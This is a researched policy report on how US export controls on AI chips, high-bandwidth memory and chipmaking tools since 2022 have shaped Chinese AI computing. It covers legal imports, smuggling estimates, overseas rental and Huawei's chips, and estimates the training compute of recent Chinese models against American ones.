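# How US chip export controls since 2022 have affected China's largest AI training runs

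## What the export rules restrict and which chips stayed legal

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the chips that train the largest AI models, the memory those chips use and the equipment that makes them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022 and made large revisions in October 2023 and December 2024. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the purpose as keeping advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance.

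Most of the chips in question come from Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI training. Nvidia responded to the first two rules by designing weaker chips for China, the A800, H800 and H20, each below the limits then in force. Because of these compliant chips, the rules' effect on Chinese training depends on seemingly minor details, above all which property of a chip a limit covers.

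### What a training run needs from its chips

Training a language model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, adjusting some of them slightly, and repeating the process. Developers spread this work over thousands of chips. Each chip needs fast arithmetic units and memory fast enough to keep those units supplied with data. It also needs fast links to other chips, because each holds only part of the model or data and they have to combine their results at each step. If the memory or links are too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time.

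A limit on any one of these raises the price of a run without forbidding it. The length of a run is roughly

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per chip per day × share of peak achieved)

A training run of 10^25 operations on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips takes about 29 days if the developer achieves 40% of each chip's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With chips 15% as fast, the run takes 195 days, or the developer can buy 67,000 of them and still finish in about a month. Slower links between chips reduce the share of peak speed achieved, and a drop from 40% to 30% extends the 29-day run to 39 days. Slower hardware therefore requires more chips, electricity, engineering and time. These requirements become prohibitive at some scale, but the calculation has no threshold beyond which a run is impossible.

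Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Accessible compute is the capacity a developer can use, wherever the chips are, and installed compute is the capacity of the AI chips located in a country. Accessible and installed compute differ when Chinese companies use chips in foreign data centres over a network, an arrangement known as overseas rental. A "compute gap" is a ratio of American to Chinese computing power. It may be much wider for national totals than for single training runs.

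To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit arithmetic speed. Some newer estimates use Nvidia's B300 as the unit instead, and one B300-equivalent (B300e) is roughly 2.5 H100e. Both units ignore memory and the connections between chips, so an H800 counts as a full H100e despite its slower connections, and an H20 counts as 0.15 despite having faster memory than the H100.

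### October 2022: a chip had to pass two limits

The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it reached limits on both its arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. BIS measured arithmetic speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. Its example was a chip that reaches this threshold with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since these chips usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long.

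The threshold for links was a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in both directions, over all the chip's inputs and outputs. BIS left out traffic to and from volatile memory, the working memory beside the processor, so the rule did not limit memory speed. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the link speed, so a software cap that a customer could lift would not have made a chip legal.

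The chip controls took effect on 21 October 2022. Exporting chips above the limits to China required a licence, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. Because Nvidia has its chips made abroad, BIS also used foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to certain goods made in other countries with American technology, software or tools.

Nvidia's two leading chips both met or exceeded the two limits. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 4,992 when multiplied by 16, and its links run at 600 GB/s. The H100 does 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, which gives about 15,800 when multiplied by 8, and its links run at 900 GB/s. To sell either chip in China, Nvidia had to bring only one of the two numbers below its limit. Getting below 4,800 would have meant cutting the A100's computing speed by 4% and the H100's by 70%, whereas slowing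 the links would leave computing speed unchanged. Nvidia slowed the links on both chips to 400 GB/s and sold them as the A800 and the H800.

The H800 therefore kept the H100's full speed at the precisions AI training uses. Its buyers lost some efficiency when chips within a server exchange results, but programmers can recover part of that by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less, or communicate while they calculate. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for doing so, trained its V3 model on H800s. The October 2022 rule thus stopped sales of the H100 to Chinese companies but let them buy a very similar chip.

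### October 2023: density replaces the link test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to the same view, reporting in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned chips not covered by the first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS removed interconnect bandwidth as a parameter and added performance density.

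The arithmetic measure survived under a new name, total processing performance (TPP), with a tighter definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Manufacturers cannot use in this calculation the higher speeds they advertise for "sparse" tables, in which the chip skips zeros.

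Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. If Nvidia had split an H100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and together they would do the work of the original. But each would still have the H100's performance density of 19.4, far over the new limit. The control doesn't cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density. A tenth of an H100 would fall just under that threshold, but a cluster of such chips would need ten times as many of them and far more wiring.

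The thresholds form two tiers:

- Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, need a licence, which BIS presumes it will deny for China.
- Data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92, could go to China under a licence exception if the exporter notified BIS first and the agency did not object within 25 days.

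Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new rule also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and that it applied to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and even the RTX 4090, a video game card. BIS was responding to reports that Chinese firms bought chips through foreign subsidiaries and ran data centres abroad. It asked cloud companies for comments on chip rental but did not restrict it. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that a rule on remote access came only in November 2026.

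BIS had set 17 November 2023 as the effective date, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). This ended legal sales of the A800 and H800, which had complied with the earlier rules. Nvidia had offered the A800 since late 2022 and the H800 since early 2023, so Chinese companies had about a year to buy the first and a little over half a year to buy the second.

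### Five chips against three rules

The table applies the thresholds to the chips that matter most for Chinese training. The speed, link and memory figures for the A100 and H100 are the ones Nvidia advertises for the 80-gigabyte versions that mount on its server boards. For the three chips made for China, the table uses widely reported figures. The densities assume a die area of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the other three.

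| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | December 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | Legal | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
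| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | Legal | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Below the limit (not yet on sale) | Legal | Legal until April 2025 |

The H20 falls just below the 2023 thresholds for the notification tier. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400 and its density is 9% below 3.2, and reaching either number would have put it in that tier. Nvidia kept the density low by using a die the size of the H100's with much of the arithmetic hardware switched off. The switched-off silicon still counts as area, which lowers the density.

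Once the rules stopped limiting the speed of links between chips, Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 GB/s link speed as the H100. No rule had limited a processor's memory speed, and the H20's memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. But the H20's arithmetic speed is 85% lower.

### Why the H20 runs models better than it trains them

That loss matters more when a chip performs many operations on each number it fetches from memory. At 8 bits, the H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while the H20 can do 74.

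To produce each word or word fragment for a single user, a chip running a trained model must read every weight in use (weights are numbers set during training), but it performs only two operations per weight. At 8 bits, each weight takes up one byte, and two operations per byte is far below what the H20 or the H100 can manage. Both chips therefore spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, and the H20 is about 19% faster because it has faster memory. When an operator serves many users together, the chip can read the weights once for all of them. In this idealised calculation, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at around 295, so the H100 gains on the H20 beyond about 37 users.

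In training, a chip processes thousands of words of text each time it reads the model's weights, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and an H20 does roughly 15% of an H100's work. The technology news site Verdict, citing Bloomberg, likewise reported that the H20 falls short of Nvidia's best chips in training but remains suitable for inference, the running of finished models.

The distinction has become less clear since developers began relying on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and is then trained to favour the ones that score well. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing in that phase. H20s can therefore help train a new model, even if they are poorly suited to the first and usually largest phase, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

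Some Chinese companies may have used H20s for training. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* alleged that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had installed them in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this "very likely" broke a separate restriction, in force since 2022, on supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. If the group was right, a chip that was legal to sell could still be illegal to install in large enough numbers. That restriction is hard to enforce because the exporter has to know what the buyer will build.

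### December 2024: memory and the means of production

By late 2024 Chinese companies could also buy AI chips from their own country's industry, and the third rule was aimed mainly at that industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. It did not change the thresholds for processors. A faster processor needs faster memory to make use of its speed, and China's domestic AI chips depended on imported HBM.

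The HBM control covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which included every HBM stack in production at the time. BIS again based the limit on density so that buyers could not get around it by using more, smaller stacks. Exporters had to comply by 31 December 2024. BIS presumes it will deny licences for sales to Chinese buyers. A licence exception lets American and allied chip designers send the less advanced stacks (below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre) to packaging plants in China that American or allied companies own and run, provided they track what goes in and what comes back.

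The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that its limits on processors already addressed those products. But those limits did not include memory speed, and Nvidia's H20 fell below all of them. From the end of 2024, a Chinese chip designer could not import HBM stacks for its own processor, but a Chinese cloud company could still buy the same kind of memory inside an H20. For a while, the rules therefore restricted China's effort to replace Nvidia's chips more than its purchases of them.

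The other measures of December 2024 concerned factories. Since October 2022, BIS had restricted equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before supporting such production in China, but it found that Chinese firms were still buying tools made outside the United States. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports new controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool, and 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of organisations that American exporters may not supply without a licence.

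For some of the listed companies, BIS applies US rules to foreign-made equipment that contains a component made with American tools. Chip factories around the world use such tools, so BIS told exporters to presume that any machine with even one integrated circuit is covered. It largely exempted shipments from a list of partner countries with their own export controls, so what equipment these companies can buy depends partly on those governments.

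The restrictions on HBM and factory tools could not affect training runs immediately. A shortage of either reduces the number of Chinese chips available a year or more later, once stocks run down and planned production lines fail to open.

### The H20's licence requirement and its reversal

Nvidia began selling the H20 in the first half of 2024 and could export it to China without a licence for about a year. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that these exports now required a licence, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. The H20 was still below every published threshold, but the government restricted it through a notice to Nvidia. The company first expected to write off $5.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia (2025) reported a final charge of $4.5 billion and H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April. Those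 sales suggest strong Chinese demand for the chip, even though it had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance.

In July 2025, about three months after the ban on unlicensed H20 sales began, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow sales again as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025). The licence requirement remained in place. Chinese companies' access to the H20, and later the much faster H200, now depended on the US government's willingness to grant licences and no longer on the chips' technical specifications.

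## How Chinese developers got computing power under the controls

Legal imports accounted for about a sixth of the computing power that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. The rest came from smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. Nobody publishes a full count for any of these channels, and the estimates for smuggling and rental could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

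### Legal purchases

The most complete tally is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Before the first rule took effect, Chinese buyers had acquired about 198,000 A100s, equal to 62,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). They bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s while those chips were legal, adding 155,000 H100e. They then bought 1.5 million H20s, which added only 224,000 H100e because each chip is much slower than an H100. With some smaller purchases from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, the total is about 463,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000.

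Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, gives almost the same figure for the H20 in *Diversion and resale* (2026): around 220,000 H100e, at a cost of nearly $18 billion. The two figures aren't independent, because ChinaTalk took its sales data from Epoch AI. Legal sales are the easiest channel to estimate, because Nvidia and AMD report their revenue.

Nearly half of this legal stock is H20s, which are better suited to running models than to training them. The A100s, A800s and H800s are better for training and amount to about 217,000 H100e, nearly all of it at least three years old. H20 sales did not resume after the US allowed them again in July 2025, because China then restricted imports.

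### Smuggling

Once the H20 was the best chip Chinese developers could legally buy, smuggled chips were faster and cost less for the same computing power. The figures above imply a price of about $12,000 per H20, or $80,000 for computing power equal to one H100. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a smuggler who handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. Buyers of smuggled chips gave up Nvidia's technical support, and ChinaTalk suggests this could make large clusters of those chips hard to maintain.

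Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, by counting chips that left legal supply chains and by counting chips that reached buyers in China. The two counts should roughly agree because each smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected indictments, plea deals and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

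For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It knew much less about sales per dealer, and usually used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

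Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the first. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, about a third of the computing power installed in China, and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the dealer-based estimate, even though that estimate got less weight, because occasional very high draws pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the interval, since an extreme draw from one distribution is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. The narrower interval is justified only if the two estimates' errors are independent, but both estimates rely on some of the same press reports.

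#### How the detection rate drives the range

Most of the spread in the first estimate comes from a single assumption, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median is 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). A total of 530,000 H100e at 25% detection implies that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged diversions were real and reached China. If that number stays fixed, the total changes as follows:

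| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

Epoch AI gives the upper estimate for the share of the trade that investigators have detected as 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. The discrepancy matters little, because moving from 60% to 80% changes the estimated total by only about 50,000 H100e, compared with about 800,000 for moving from 10% to 25%. The available evidence does not establish whether investigators have found a tenth of the trade or most of it.

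#### The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged H100e. The larger involves servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, on charges of leading a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) notes that prosecutors did not name Supermicro in the case. Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion corresponds to 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, about a fifth of the total, but alleges that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of them arrived.

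The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections accounted for the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch AI estimated that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 unaccounted for had reached China, which would be up to the equivalent of 111,000 H100s.

Nvidia denies that any of Megaspeed's chips are missing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*). But Bloomberg has since found that Nvidia gave US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they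 held no Megaspeed hardware. In November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it ended all sales to the company, Megaspeed brought no fewer than 17,544 Nvidia GB300s into Malaysia, according to that country's trade records. These records cast doubt on Nvidia's oversight, but they show chips entering Malaysia, not China.

A newer allegation is much larger. The Information (2026) reported that the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive had facilitated shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), The Information counted 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so this would be roughly 240,000 H100e, more than twice Epoch AI's highest estimate for Megaspeed. Epoch AI's total would not necessarily rise by the difference, because Epoch AI had already assumed that most smuggling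 was undiscovered, and that assumption may already cover these chips.

#### Other evidence on the scale

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would make up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, though the share could be from 1% to 40%. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips. ChinaTalk estimates that the total smuggled through 2025 is equivalent to 452,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

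The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy because they are partly based on the same work. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its dealer model on CNAS's work. A single new case can also change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro news.

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on guesses about dealers or detection. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could produce this gap because smugglers have to deceive the exporting country but can sell the chips legally in China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion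 difference would correspond to about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, since national trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

Documents that identify particular chips cover far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, well under 1% of the value that Epoch AI's median implies. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, most of them for institutions with ties to the government and defence industry. These findings confirm that restricted chips reach China but are almost no help in estimating how many.

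### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not apply to selling computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore generally rent H100s to a company in Beijing that could not have imported them.

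ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and scaled up the total to account for any it had missed. The largest uncertainty concerns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

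If the median is right, rental is the largest single channel, and it includes many of the newest chips. The delay in sending data between China and the data centre should matter little for large training runs, because the chips exchange results mainly with one another, inside the data centre. The developer only has to deliver the data beforehand and collect the finished model. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia servers there and bring them home. ChinaTalk nevertheless doubts that rental helps with large training runs, because of the delay. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

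#### The November 2026 rule

The US government began to close this channel on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries. The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. It does not forbid rental itself.

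Computing power is significant above a combined TPP of 12,000,000, at one data centre or across a group of linked ones. With the H100's TPP of about 15,800, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of large training runs. It would need almost 13 months for a run of 10^25 operations, which takes 10,000 H100s about 29 days. Customers need fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B300 has its highest TPP, about 54,000, at 4 bits, so roughly 220 of them, or about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, are enough.

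The rule covers links between data centres because an operator could otherwise split one large cluster into many small ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a whole. The rule also covers chips that an operator already owns and later switches to Chinese customers. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

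Data centres that already provided computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Chinese companies may therefore still be using much of the overseas capacity ChinaTalk estimated. The legal status of earlier rentals is also less settled than it seemed, since Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about it contestable. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

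### Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk estimates the output of China's own chip designers at 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei, the telecommunications company that leads the Chinese industry, supplied 701,000 H100e, more than three-quarters of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated speed. On ChinaTalk's figures, this is true only if smuggled chips are excluded, because China obtained 441,000 H100e of Nvidia chips legally and about 452,000 through smuggling.

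Many of Huawei's chips were designed in China but manufactured elsewhere. In 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, through a proxy called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korean suppliers. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the new limits on memory took effect.

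As the TSMC dies run out, Huawei has to rely more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's latest chips. A less mature process also produces more defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one. This is probably why Huawei shrank the two processor dies in its new Ascend 950 from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each. The 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

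Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and it estimated where the memory for each group would come from:

- 750,000 chips use a slower, cheaper kind of memory in place of HBM.
- 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling.
- 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The share is no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably run out this year, and with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's share could stay around 1% through 2028.

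These chips also do less training than their rated speed suggests, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. CNAS counted 22 notable models built entirely in China by early 2025 whose training hardware was public. Only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

### A ledger for the end of 2025

The table adds the channels twice, once with each of the two smuggling estimates that run through 2025. All other figures are ChinaTalk's.

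| Channel | H100e, with ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate | H100e, with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 660,000 | 194,000–1.3 million (ChinaTalk); 290,000–1.6 million (Epoch AI) |
| **Installed in China** | **1.8 million** | **2.0 million** | |
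| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Accessible to Chinese companies** | **2.8 million** | **3.1 million** | 1.8–4.8 million (ChinaTalk) |

The table's totals roughly agree with figures Epoch AI published separately. Epoch AI described nearly 300,000 H100e as about a quarter of China's legal imports and domestic production combined, which implies roughly 1.2 million from those two channels, compared with 1.37 million in the table. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e to the 1.2 million gives about 1.9 million installed, of which 35% were smuggled, consistent with the "third" in Epoch AI's summary.

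The estimates for legal imports and Chinese-made chips use similar methods, multiplying estimated sales or production by each chip's rated speed. The smuggling figures instead come from simulations that depend on assumptions about undiscovered cases, and the rental figure comes from applying a multiplier to a list of projects. The dates also don't match exactly, because some of the smaller Chinese chipmakers' figures stop in mid-2025. Adding medians tends to understate the total when an estimate could be too low by much more than it could be too high, as with smuggling.

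Some chips may also be counted in the wrong row. If Megaspeed's missing processors never left Malaysia and serve Chinese customers from there, they should be counted as rented. China's installed compute would then be up to 111,000 H100e lower. The compute available to Chinese companies would stay the same, unless ChinaTalk had already counted those chips as rented.

In a second calculation for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated the computing power needed to train and run China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk says the two authors compared notes only after finishing, so their agreement is the best support for the total, though ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude. The agreement does not show how the total divides among the channels.

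## How large Chinese training runs are and whether the gap has widened

The largest Chinese training runs of 2026 whose size outsiders can estimate used between 10^25 and roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The American company Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 on its Llama 3.1 model in mid-2024. The gap between the largest individual US and Chinese runs has probably widened since 2022, though estimates of how fast vary a lot. Published ratios between the two countries' accessible and installed compute come from methods too different to show a trend.

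### DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example

Few developers publish their training compute, but many publish enough to calculate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Most large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which use a small part of the network for each token, so the formula counts only the parameters used, called active parameters. It omits some work, such as comparing each token with others in the text, so its results are approximate.

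DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The company also reported using 2,048 H800s for about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 54 days. To finish in that time, each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations per second, which is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak and 17% of its 8-bit peak. That rate is plausible for a model trained largely at 8 bits, so the two figures are consistent. However, both come from DeepSeek, and neither includes the experiments that preceded the final run.

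### The runs of 2025 and 2026

The table applies the same formula to later Chinese models and adds three American runs for comparison.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2,048 H800s |
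| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | Not disclosed |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | H800s |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Disputed |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Over 50,000 Chinese chips |
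| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Mid-2026 | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 | Not disclosed |
| *Llama 3.1 405B (Meta)* | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | H100s |
| *o1 (OpenAI)* | 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 4 × 10^25 (speculative) | Not disclosed |
| *Grok 4 (xAI)* | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 × 10^26 (estimated) | Nvidia chips |

The Chinese developers disclosed the inputs for every model except Kimi K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's R1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), but Moonshot has not said how much text it used. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat-2.0 and estimated K3's training compute at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although the stated inputs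 multiply to 2.2 × 10^25. The estimate would be 1.2 × 10^25 with 20 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 with 50 trillion.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) implies that the compute used in DeepSeek's largest training run tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, a rate of about 2.3x a year. Chinese growth looks much slower when measured from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, because V4-Pro used only a quarter more compute than that model. Qwen2.5-72B was released three months before V3 and used more than twice as much compute. It is not a mixture of experts, so it uses all its parameters on every token. These comparisons don't settle how fast the Chinese frontier has moved, because developers of closed models, including ByteDance, don't publish the figures needed to estimate their training compute.

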